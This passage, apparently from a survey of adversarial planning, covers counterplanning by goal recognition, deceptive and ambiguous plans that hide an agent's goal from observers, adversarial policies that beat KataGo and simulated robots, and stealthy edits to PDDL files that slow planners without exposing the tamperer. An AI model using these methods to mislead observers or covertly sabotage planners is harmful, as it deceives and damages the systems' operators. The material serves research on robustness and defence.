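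CADET, the Army planning tool that Kott and Ownby discuss, also relies on rules. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, give the example of a unit that passes through friendly lines to attack. If the enemy has artillery in range, CADET adds an artillery attack as the likely reaction and a strike on that artillery as the counteraction. The chain always stops there, because further steps added detail without making the plan more useful. A rule may also predict a reaction that an intelligent enemy would avoid because the counteraction would hurt it too much. To test CADET, Kott and colleagues had it plan operations from five Army exercise scenarios for which staff officers had already written plans. A retired officer then changed 2% or 3% of CADET's entries. To hide the source from the judges, the experimenters also produced tidied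 versions of the human plans and versions of CADET's plans with added spelling mistakes. The judges gave CADET's plans and the staff's plans similar grades, and because the source was hidden, prejudice about computers is unlikely to explain this result. CADET's plans took about 0.4 hours of human work, compared with 16 for the staff's. However, the judges graded the plans only as documents, without an enemy trying to defeat them.

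### Guessing the goal and finding a bottleneck

An expert has to write rules like these for every new subject. *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2018) replaced them with a general method that needs only the two sides' planning tasks and a list of the rival's possible goals. The method combines two existing techniques.

The first is goal recognition, which infers an agent's goal from its actions. The version they use, by Ramírez and Geffner, runs a planner for each candidate goal and compares the optimal plan that fits the observed actions with the optimal plan that does not. If the observed actions are a detour on the way to a goal, that goal becomes less likely.

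The second technique is to look for landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. If the only way into a castle is over a drawbridge, being on the drawbridge is a landmark for getting inside. The goal itself is always a landmark. Finding all landmarks is as hard as solving the planning task, but programs can find many of them quickly.

The method then works as follows:

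1. Use the observed actions to estimate how likely each candidate goal is, and keep the most likely ones.
2. Find the landmarks that these goals have in common.
3. Keep those that some action of the blocker can make false.
4. For each of these, compute the rival's cheapest plan to reach it and the blocker's cheapest plan to prevent it. Discard the landmark if the rival gets there first.
5. Of the remaining landmarks, choose the one that the rival would reach soonest, and carry out the blocker's plan for it.

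Suppose a thief starts at (0, 0) on a grid. One street runs east to a gate at (5, 0), and another runs north to a gate at (0, 5). The thief has to stay on the streets, but a guard can cut through buildings. The guard blocks a cell by standing on it.

The thief first steps to (1, 0). Both gates were 5 steps away before this move. A plan for the north gate that begins with this step takes 7 steps, and every plan for the east gate begins with it, so the guard concludes that the thief is heading east. Every remaining cell on the eastern street is a landmark. The table shows how many steps each side needs from now on, for three possible positions of the guard.

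| Cell | Thief | Guard at (4, 2) | Guard at (4, 3) | Guard at (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| (4, 0) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| (5, 0), the gate | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

From (4, 2), the guard can get to (4, 0) or the gate in time. He chooses (4, 0) because the thief would reach it sooner. From (4, 4), he is one step late at both cells and even later at the others, so the method finds no plan.

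From (4, 3), the guard would reach (4, 0) at the same time as the thief. In this paper, Pozanco and colleagues assume that the blocker's action goes first when two actions conflict, so the guard succeeds. In their later work, conflicting actions both fail and the blocker must need strictly fewer steps than its opponent, so the same guard has no blocking plan. As in the drone game and the five-state game, the outcome depends on an assumption about simultaneous moves.

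### What the first tests measured

Pozanco and colleagues tested the method on ten random tasks in each setting. They varied how much of its plan the rival had carried out before the blocker guessed its goal. The table shows the share of tasks in which the blocker, using an optimal planner for goal recognition, guessed the goal correctly and the share in which it stopped the rival.

| Setting | What the blocker does | Correct guess, 10% seen | Correct guess, 70% seen | Stopped, 10% seen | Stopped, 70% seen |
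|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivery | Breaks a truck or plane | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| City map, 4 possible goals | Sets up a checkpoint | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| City map, 10 possible goals | Sets up a checkpoint | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Computer intrusion | Changes passwords or encrypts data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stacking blocks | Paints a block so the rival cannot lift it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
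| Grid with locked doors | Steals a key or changes a lock | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Watching for longer usually improved the guess, but it left the blocker less time and fewer landmarks to block. In parcel delivery, the share of correct guesses rose from 60% to 90%, yet the blocker stopped slightly fewer rivals. A blocker can also guess wrong and still succeed if the true goal and the guessed goal share a landmark. This explains why, in block stacking, the blocker stopped more rivals than it identified when it had seen little of their plans.

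With ten tasks per setting, each task counts for 0.1, so the small differences mean little. In every setting except the grid, the blocker's plans averaged one action, so it could paint a block or break a truck without travelling first. Those tests therefore mostly measured how well it guessed the rival's goal. In the grid, the blocker had to travel and its plans averaged 4.5 actions, and it never stopped more than three rivals in ten with this planner.

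Computing time is another obstacle. The optimal planner took between 14 and 18 minutes on average to recognise the goal in the block-stacking tasks. *Online Goal Recognition as Reasoning over Landmarks* (2018) explains that methods of this kind are slow because they run a planner many times to work out the different ways the rival could reach each goal.

### Moving before the goal is clear

The blocker in these tests did nothing until the most likely goals had a landmark in common that it could still reach. By then, the rival was often too close to its goal. In the street example, the guard at (4, 4) stood still while the thief took the first step, and he was one step late. If he had moved south to (4, 3) during that step, he would have arrived at the same time as the thief. But if the thief had gone north, that move would have made him two steps late instead of one. Moving early therefore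 helps only if the blocker has a sensible way to choose the direction.

Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, choose it as follows. For each candidate goal, the blocker lists the landmarks that it could still prevent in time. A landmark that appears on several of these lists gets a higher weight. The blocker then looks for a centroid, a state from which these landmarks are as close as possible on average. If $h^*(s, L)$ is the cost of preventing landmark $L$ from state $s$, and $w_L$ is its weight, a centroid is a reachable state that minimizes

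$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{L} w_L\, h^*(s, L),$$

where $n$ is the number of different landmarks. The blocker takes one step towards the centroid, observes the rival's next action and repeats the calculation. As soon as the most likely goals share a landmark that it can prevent in time, it switches to the earlier method.

The example is a city of 5 by 5 cells with a river. A fugitive starts in one corner, the other three corners hold a bus station, a train station and an airport, and a police car waits at (5, 2), next to the airport. At first, no landmark is common to all three goals. The bus station, train station and airport are each a landmark for only one goal, so each gets a weight of 1/9. Three cells in the middle are landmarks for both the bus and train stations, so they get 2/9. The car therefore drives west to (4, 2). Meanwhile the fugitive steps north, which makes the airport unlikely,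 and both of her remaining routes pass through (3, 2). She is two steps from that cell and the car is now one step away, so the police close it in time. If the car had waited, it would also have been two steps away, which is too late under the stricter rule.

If the fugitive had been heading for the airport, the car could have closed the airport by moving one step south, and driving west would have been a mistake. Pozanco and colleagues acknowledge that in some tasks, moving towards the centroid makes the rival impossible to stop. So the rule aims to do well on average but, unlike a minimax strategy, does not limit the worst case.

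They compared it with three alternatives on 100 random tasks in each of four domains. The first is the police game on a larger map, where the fugitive must also make a call from a phone booth that the police have not tapped. In the second, a robot stacks blocks into words, and the blocker has to fetch paint from another room to spoil them. In the third, a rover collects samples on Mars and a Martian steals them. In the fourth, two companies compete to hire the same graduates. The table shows the share of rivals that each blocker stopped.

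| Domain | Waits | Moves at random | Heads for a random target | Heads for the centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Painted blocks | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Rover and Martian | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hiring | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The improvement over waiting is large in the first two domains. With 100 tasks, a difference of 0.1 could easily be due to chance, so only the painted blocks show a clear advantage for the centroid over a randomly chosen target. The small gain on Mars makes sense because the Martian can reach any place from any other in one action, so it hardly matters where it waits. Pozanco and colleagues also conclude that even random movement is usually better than standing still, but the success rates support this only for the painted blocks.

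### The rival's reply

In these tests, the rival followed an optimal plan and ignored the blocker. A real fugitive who knows someone is watching can choose a route that misleads the observer, which researchers call deceptive path planning. Pozanco and colleagues leave such rivals to future work, but a small example shows how much they can matter.

A thief starts at (0, 0) on an open grid and wants to leave through the gate at (6, 2). The only other gate is at (2, 6), and both are 8 steps from his start. A guard at (4, 4) is 4 steps from each gate and moves only when one looks more likely than the other to be the thief's goal. The guard is already at a centroid, so moving early would not help him.

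| Thief's route | Steps before the guard has reason to head for (6, 2) | Steps the thief has left | Steps the guard needs | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East along the bottom row, then north | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Through (2, 2), then east | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| North to (0, 3), then east, then south | 6 at the earliest | 4 | 7 | 10 |

On the first route, the guard arrives in time. The second route is just as short, but its first four steps also lie on a shortest route to the other gate, so the guard can't tell from them which gate the thief is heading for, and the thief escapes. On the third route, the thief's third step makes the other gate look more likely, and the guard sets off in the wrong direction. After six steps the two gates look equally likely again, but by then the guard is seven steps from the right one. The feint adds two steps to the thief's route.

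The guard has seen every step correctly, but he mistakenly assumed that the thief would take a shortest route to the goal, so a better camera would not help him. A thief who had lost his way could make the same movements and cause the same mistake. Here an opponent's ordinary actions give the planner a false belief, although nobody has tampered with its files or sensors. Text planted to mislead a language model also works through what the model observes.

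The guard could ignore the thief's movements and toss a coin at the start to decide which gate to walk to. He would arrive long before the thief and stop him half the time, whatever route the thief took. This works only if the thief cannot see where the guard is going. Pozanco and colleagues reject betting on one exit because they want some assurance that the police will stop the fugitive, but a bet may be the best the police can do against a good deceiver.

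### Plans that hide the goal

An agent can hide its goal more systematically if the observer's sensors miss some details. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, assume that the observer knows the agent's planning task and a list of candidate goals, but sees only a signal for each action. Different actions can produce the same signal. The observer keeps a belief, the set of all states that fit the signals so far. After a new signal $o$, the belief $b$ becomes

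$$b' = \{\, s' : s' \text{ results from some action } a \text{ in some } s \in b, \text{ and } O(a, s') = o \,\},$$

where $O$ gives the signal for an action and the state it leads to.

In one example, a robot arm moves blocks, and an observer can tell from its signals what kind of action it took but not which block it used. Suppose three blocks stand on a table. After the arm picks one up, the observer must consider three possible states. After the arm puts it on another block, there are six, because each of the three blocks could be on either of the other two. If the candidate goals are these same six arrangements, the observer has learned nothing about which one the robot wanted.

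A $k$-ambiguous plan reaches the true goal and leaves at least $k$ candidate goals possible in the observer's final belief. The plan above is 6-ambiguous. The same framework can produce legible plans, which leave at most a given number of goals possible and so help a teammate understand what the robot is doing. For example, a robot that assembles either chairs or tables can show that it is building a chair by starting with the seat, since both have legs but only the chair has a seat.

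Such plans can be very hard to find because the search must track sets of states. Ten true-or-false facts allow 1,024 states, but $2^{1024}$ sets of states. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which roughly means the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Their algorithm finds a plan whenever one exists, and they demonstrated it on a physical robot in a cooking task.

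Under the definition, the observer receives the signals only after the robot has finished, so the guarantee does not protect a thief from a guard who reacts along the way. The definition also counts every course of events that fits the signals, however unlikely. An observer who knew the robot's program could run it once for each candidate goal and rule out the goals that would have produced different signals. The robot would then need to choose among its plans at random, for the same reason as the planner in the five-state game.

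### Predicting an opponent is only half the task

Goal recognition is one form of opponent modelling, which *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) defines as using prior knowledge and observations to predict an opponent's behaviour. Other forms learn from records of earlier games, for example to predict whether a team of football robots will attack or defend. These methods can work when nobody can write down the opponent's planning task, but they need data.

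Nashed and Zilberstein criticise goal recognition for assuming that the observed agent acts optimally and for requiring an accurate model of how it makes decisions. The thief at the two gates exploited the assumption of optimality. Nashed and Zilberstein also point out that the whole field assumes better predictions lead to better play, though many studies never test this. The parcel-delivery tasks show why studies should test it, because the blocker guessed most accurately after seeing 70% of the plan but stopped the fewest rivals at that point.

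Acting on a correct prediction can also be a mistake. A player who exploits a weakness at once may reveal that he has noticed it, and the opponent can then correct it before a more important moment. A method of exploiting others can itself have weaknesses, as the guard's did.

### A missing road and an extra goal

Errors in the blocker's model can also help the rival without deception. In the street example, suppose the guard's map omits an alley that leaves the street at (3, 0) and rejoins it at the gate. The guard at (4, 2) still goes to (4, 0) because every route on his map passes through it. The thief takes the alley and, if the guard stays at (4, 0), leaves through the gate.

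With the correct map, (4, 0) would not have been a landmark and the guard would have gone to the gate. He could reach it in 3 steps, while the thief needed 4. The gate is a landmark even if the map leaves out roads, because it is the thief's goal. Blocking an early landmark stops the rival sooner, but more of the map has to be right. A guard who doubts his map should therefore wait at the gate if he has time to get there.

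This protection disappears if the list of candidate goals omits the real one. If the thief is heading for an unlisted pier, the method picks the most likely of the listed goals and may send the guard to the wrong side of the city. Listing every imaginable destination does not solve the problem, because each additional goal that fits the observations can remove landmarks from the common set, until none remain and the method produces no plan. In the robber game, by contrast, a planner kept its guarantee even if it listed a hiding place that the robber could not use.

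## Beating a strong Go program with legal moves

The guard at the two gates wrongly assumed that the thief would take a shortest route. Even a planner that knows the rules of a game exactly can misjudge certain positions, and an opponent who discovers those positions can steer the game towards them. This happened to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying the last empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so a perfect player, unlike the planner in the robber game, would not need to randomise or hide its method. But Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, far too many for any program to compute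 perfect play.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a search with a neural network, as its creator David Wu describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). For any position, the network estimates how likely each move is to be good (the policy) and how likely each side is to win (the value). The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. On KataGo's turn, it follows the move $c$ with the highest score

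$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after $c$, and $\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for $c$. $S$ is the number of positions in the tree from this point on, $S(c)$ is the number after $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. On the opponent's turn, the search mirrors this rule to favour moves that are bad for KataGo.

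Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the tree holds 10 positions from here on: the current one, 8 after move A and 1 after move B. Move A has an average value of 0.6 and a policy probability of 0.7, so it scores 0.6 + 0.7 × 3/9 ≈ 0.83. For move B these are 0.5 and 0.3, so it scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.95. The search examines B next because B has hardly been examined. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

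This approximates minimax, but the search rarely reaches the end of the game, so it relies on the network's values at the edge of the tree. The network learned those values from games KataGo played against itself, about 57 million by 2022.

KataGo's search budget is the number of positions it examines per move, called visits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that with one visit, which means no search, KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits it plays better than any human.

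### Training an opponent against a fixed program

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the victim. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass on its turn. During training and play, it could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but it could not see the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can download a program has at least this much access to it.

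The training resembled KataGo's own, with two changes. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. When its search came to KataGo's turn, it drew a move from KataGo's policy instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. The result is an approximate best response to KataGo, like the robber's reply in Double Oracle, but the adversary had to learn it by trial and error.

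The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so it first played an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it faced later versions and then opponents with larger search budgets, up to 131,072 visits.

The first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It secured one corner and left scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring the territory around them. Human players would agree to remove such stones before counting, but these games used computer rules. KataGo had trained under those rules, among others, and Wang and colleagues had set it to play by them. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but it could not beat KataGo with 32 visits or more.

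Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But the patch created a new weakness. In positions where neither side should move, the patched KataGo had to move anyway and lost stones. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

Further training against the patched program produced a much stronger attack, which also worked without the patch. The table shows its results against the unpatched 2022 version of KataGo. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

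| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows are less certain. The last figure comes from 50 games, so a true rate of 60% or 80% could fit it too. KataGo also ran many parts of its search in parallel so that those games would finish in reasonable time, and this tends to weaken its play for a given number of visits.

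Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary ranked as a novice over more than 2,300 games on a public server. Amateurs beat it, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

### A ring of stones

In the successful attack, the adversary builds a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures all of it. A human player of modest strength would see the danger and save the ring in time. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

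Wu hypothesizes that information travels around the ring inside the network, which does not detect when the information has returned to its starting point and so counts the same empty points several times. If a ring had 3 empty points left and the network counted each three times, it would rate the ring as safe as one with 9. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that rings in particular cause a problem. In one position from a real game, they broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone, which hardly affected the state of the game but dramatically changed the evaluations of many versions of KataGo.

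Here the model $Q$ equals the true task $P$. KataGo had the correct rules, its model included every move the adversary made, and nobody altered the board positions it received. The error was in the learned values, which the search uses in place of the true outcome of the game.

The error was accidental. KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the many people who played against it or studied with it had exploited the error. Rings are rare in normal games, but the adversary could produce one in almost every game. An accidental error can therefore do as much harm as a planted one if an opponent can search for it and steer the planner into it.

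### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the adversary beat two other very strong programs, Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponent's.

People did much better. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the method from game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that people outside the team ran on a public server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to win. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs.

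The adversary needed access to one program to discover the weakness, but a person could then exploit it in other programs that share it, so keeping a program's network secret would have protected it only partly. A weakness that depended on an exact sequence of moves would have been much harder to use against other programs.

### Acting in view of a robot

Three years earlier, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarial Policies* whether someone could attack a learned agent without editing its observations. Most earlier attacks made small changes to the agent's input, such as the pixels of an image. A pedestrian cannot edit the pixels a self-driving car receives, and can change what its camera records only by moving about in the street.

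Gleave and colleagues used simulated robots that had learned to play simple games against each other. They kept the victim fixed, which turns a game for two players into a learning problem for one. If $T$ gives the next state after both sides act, the adversary faces

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \quad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s),$$

where $a_\alpha$ is its own action and $a_\nu$ is the victim's, drawn from the victim's fixed policy $\pi_\nu$. The adversary does not need to know this policy. It only needs to see how the victim responds.

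In one game, a runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. The adversary, playing as the blocker, never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
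|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| View masked | 78% | at most 1% |

The masked runner did worse against a normal blocker but won 99% of its games against the adversary. So the adversary won by influencing what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games.

The runner saw accurately that the blocker was lying on the ground. Simon Weckert's phones, by contrast, made mapping software register a traffic jam that did not exist. An ideal planner never does worse for having more true information, because it can ignore what does not help. The runner, however, had learned responses to its opponent's body that worked against normal blockers but failed against this one.

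The attack was weaker in other games. In sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses, the adversary could not lie down, so it knelt in the middle instead. This worked well against one of three human-shaped victims, but less well than ordinary opponents did against the other two. The adversary won far less often when the robots had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of joint positions that the adversary could vary, 15 instead of 24. But four-legged robots may also be harder to topple, so the comparison does not show whether the number of joint positions is the cause.

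*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ruled out physical interference by separating a robot from a simulated person with a road that neither was allowed to cross. The person could therefore affect the robot only by being seen. In a typical failure, the person loitered near a corner and the robot stopped moving.

In Go, too, some researchers had edited the input, by adding two stones to the board position given to KataGo. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker with that much power could simply make KataGo resign. An attack through legal moves needs less power, so it is better evidence of what a real opponent could do.

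### Attempts at a defence

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the attack. Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, and the adversary's win rate fell to around 10%. A new adversary then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original. The retraining was still some progress, because the new adversary had to interfere physically by tripping the runner.

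In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

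Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued in the meantime. The second was nine rounds of alternately training the victim against the latest adversary and a new adversary against the improved victim. For the third, they replaced KataGo's original convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which Wu had suggested might cause the trouble with large rings. The table shows how new adversaries did against each defence, with one figure taken from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

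| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
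| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

These results cover KataGo only up to May 2024, so they do not show how well a later version would defend itself.

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then tries to take one back. But as *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains, a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that move, and the adversary uses the delay to bring a dead group back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. So here, too, the planner had the correct rule but misjudged its consequences.

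The nine rounds resemble Double Oracle, which also keeps adding each side's best response. But Double Oracle computes exact best responses, so it can prove when it has finished. A trained adversary may fail because its training went badly, so its failure doesn't prove that the victim is robust. Three victims, from rounds 5, 6 and 8, seemed fairly robust against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the round 9 adversary beat all three. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, which limited how many kinds of ring the victim could learn about.

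The defensive training made KataGo harder to beat, especially when combined with search, though an adversary with a larger budget could still succeed. The newly trained adversary in the table needed less than 5% of the victim's training effort to win at 512 visits, but it had little success at 4,096 visits, where the original attack had won 97.3% of games against KataGo without this training.

The transformer result counts against Wu's suggestion that the convolutional network was the cause. The new program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it still misjudged rings. *Beyond the Board* gives training by self-play as another possible cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because the experiments did not include a strong Go program trained in a different way.

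### Would more search help?

With unlimited search, KataGo would follow every line to the end of the game and not need the network's values. More search also helps within realistic limits. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary with about 1,600 visits per move. In each game, they found the last position from which KataGo could still have won and gave it more visits there.

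| Visits | Positions where KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

However, this adversary had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The later one, which had trained against victims with up to 131,072, set traps that took more moves to play out. In a sample of 25 lost games for each, the victim's decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture with the earlier adversary and 8.4 moves before it with the later one. If three moves are worth considering at each turn, looking two moves further ahead multiplies the number of lines to examine by nine.

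In a final test, Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits per move instead. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits are enough to examine every line of 18 moves with three choices at each turn, so the number of lines is probably not the whole explanation.

The network also determines which positions the search examines. Suppose the search has examined 100 positions after a bad move, and the network gives KataGo a 0.99 chance of winning in 99 of them and 0.01 in the one where the ring has already been captured. The average is still 0.98, so the move looks excellent. The search has to return to the capture many times before the average falls, and it may not do so if the policy gives the moves leading there a low probability. Relying less on the network would help the search find some of these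 traps sooner, but the search would also spend more of its visits on moves that the network correctly gives a low probability.

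## Slowing a planner by editing its model

KataGo's opponents had to play a whole game to exploit its weakness, but someone who can edit a planner's files can interfere without making any move in the world. The attacker Vallati and Chrpa imagine makes edits that slow the planner down but leave every plan correct. She avoids causing wrong plans because the robot would then fail and somebody would investigate.

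### Same plans, longer search

The original task $P$ and the edited task $Q$ are plan equivalent if they have exactly the same solutions. Plan dominance is weaker. $P$ is plan dominant over $Q$ if every solution of $Q$ also solves $P$, so $Q$ may lack some solutions but has no false ones. (The formal line in the paper has this implication the wrong way round, but the explanation and the example use it in this sense.)

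Dominance is not enough for the attacker, because removing solutions can expose her edits. Suppose she edits a delivery company's model so that only one of its several trucks can carry packages. Every plan still works, but an expert would soon wonder why the other trucks never leave the depot. In the extreme case $Q$ has no solutions, so $P$ dominates it trivially, and she gives herself away at once. An edit that removes only a few solutions might escape notice, but Vallati and Chrpa see no reasonable way to measure "a few", because a task typically has infinitely many solutions (a robot can walk back and forth any number of times before it delivers the ball). They therefore require equivalence.

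The attacker can keep $Q$ equivalent to $P$ and still give it more objects, more actions and more reachable states. A planner's running time can depend on all of these.

### Three edits to the ball-carrying robot

The simplest edit adds a ball to the list of objects in the problem file, without giving it a location or a goal. The robot can never pick it up, because it can only pick up a ball that is in the same room. More generally, adding an object this way doesn't change the solutions if every parameter of every action appears in at least one of that action's preconditions. Any action involving the new object then requires some fact about that object to be true already. No such fact is true at the start, so no action can ever make one true.

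Rooms do not meet this condition. The robot only has to be in one room to move to any other. If the attacker lists a room C that does not exist, the planner may send the robot from A through C to B, and that plan fails. Vallati and Chrpa therefore added no rooms to Gripper, the planning domain behind this example.

The second edit adds an operator (PDDL's general description of an action) that can never apply because two of its preconditions are mutually exclusive, or mutex. The attacker copies the operator for dropping a ball, which requires the robot to be holding the ball, and adds the precondition that the ball is already in the room. A ball cannot be in the robot's hand and in a room at the same time. Two facts are mutex if they are not both true at the start and every operator that adds one requires and deletes the other. Picking up a ball adds "holding" and deletes the ball's location,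 and dropping it does the reverse.

The third edit makes a ball vanish. The attacker copies the drop operator again and leaves out the effect that puts the ball in the room:

```
(:action drop-2
  :parameters (?b ?r)
  :precondition (and (holding ?b) (robot-in ?r))
  :effect (and (hand-free) (not (holding ?b))))
```

Afterwards the ball is neither in the hand nor in any room, and no action can bring it back. The solutions stay the same under two conditions. First, the original operators must always keep a ball either in a hand or in a room, so that none of them can recover a ball that is in neither. Second, the goal must name a place for every ball. Otherwise, if the robot starts with a ball in its hand that the goal doesn't mention, the planner could free the hand by making that ball vanish, which would be a new, false solution.

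Vallati and Chrpa give another condition for dead ends, about facts that the goal depends on and that no action can restore. Suppose every ball must be painted, only a clean ball can be painted, and no action cleans a ball. An operator that soils an unpainted ball then makes the goal unreachable. Soiling a ball after painting it does no harm, though, and a plan that ends with this pointless step is a new solution. The condition as printed does not exclude this case. Adding the requirements that painting deletes "clean" and soiling requires it would exclude the case, because the operator could then apply only to unpainted balls.

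The unused ball and the inapplicable operator add no reachable states, but the vanishing ball does. If balls can vanish, the robot with four balls and two arms can reach 810 states instead of 256, and all 554 new states are dead ends. With each further ball, the ratio between the two state counts grows by a factor that approaches 1.5.

### Five planners on five domains

Vallati and Chrpa tested the edits on LAMA, LPG, Madagascar, Probe and Dual-BFWS, five planners that work in very different ways. They took five domains from planning competitions (Barman, Childsnack, Floortile, Gripper and Spanner) and generated 20 random instances of each. Each run had 300 seconds of processor time and 4 GB of memory. They checked the resulting plans against the original files with VAL, a plan validator.

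For the dead-end edit, they merged the vanishing drop with another operator. In Gripper, the merged operator lets the robot move to another room and lose its ball in a single step. They put it at the top of the domain file because earlier experiments suggested that planners try operators near the top more often. The table shows the results for Gripper.

| Planner | Average time before the edit | Vanishing ball: time | Vanishing ball: instances solved | Inapplicable operator: time | Inapplicable operator: instances solved |
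|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-BFWS | 57.1 s | × 1.1 | −25% | × 1.0 | −20% |
| LAMA | 29.5 s | × 6.5 | −10% | × 3.5 | −10% |
| LPG | 3.1 s | × 34.4 | −35% | × 16.1 | −20% |
| Madagascar | 7.1 s | × 3.4 | −50% | × 1.3 | −30% |
| Probe | 45.1 s | × 3.5 | −40% | × 2.5 | −40% |

The slowdowns cover only the instances that a planner solved both with and without the edit, so they leave out those it could no longer solve after the edit. Dual-BFWS, for example, shows almost no slowdown from the vanishing ball, but it solved a quarter fewer instances. The percentages for solved instances are probably relative to the number solved before the edit, since one Childsnack figure is 6.7%, which is not a whole number of instances out of 20.

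No planner was robust in every domain. LPG, which slowed down most in Gripper, took only 1.1 times as long in Spanner. Dual-BFWS took 11.1 times as long in Floortile.

Adding objects usually did less harm. Vallati and Chrpa increased the number of objects of each type by 10%, or by one if there were fewer than ten. This raised LPG's time by 56.6% in Childsnack and Dual-BFWS's by 48.7% in Spanner. Probe's time never rose by more than 1.5%, though Probe solved no Childsnack instances.

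In Gripper, Dual-BFWS was 6.1% faster with the extra objects. It had discarded every fact about them, but Vallati and Chrpa suspect that the objects still changed its internal data structures and therefore the order in which it explored states. A different order can happen to reach a solution sooner. Vallati and Serina exploit this kind of sensitivity in *A General Approach for Configuring PDDL Problem Models*, using a program that reconfigures problem files to make planners faster. Vallati and Chrpa report averages without their spread, so the 6.1% difference in Gripper may also be due to chance.

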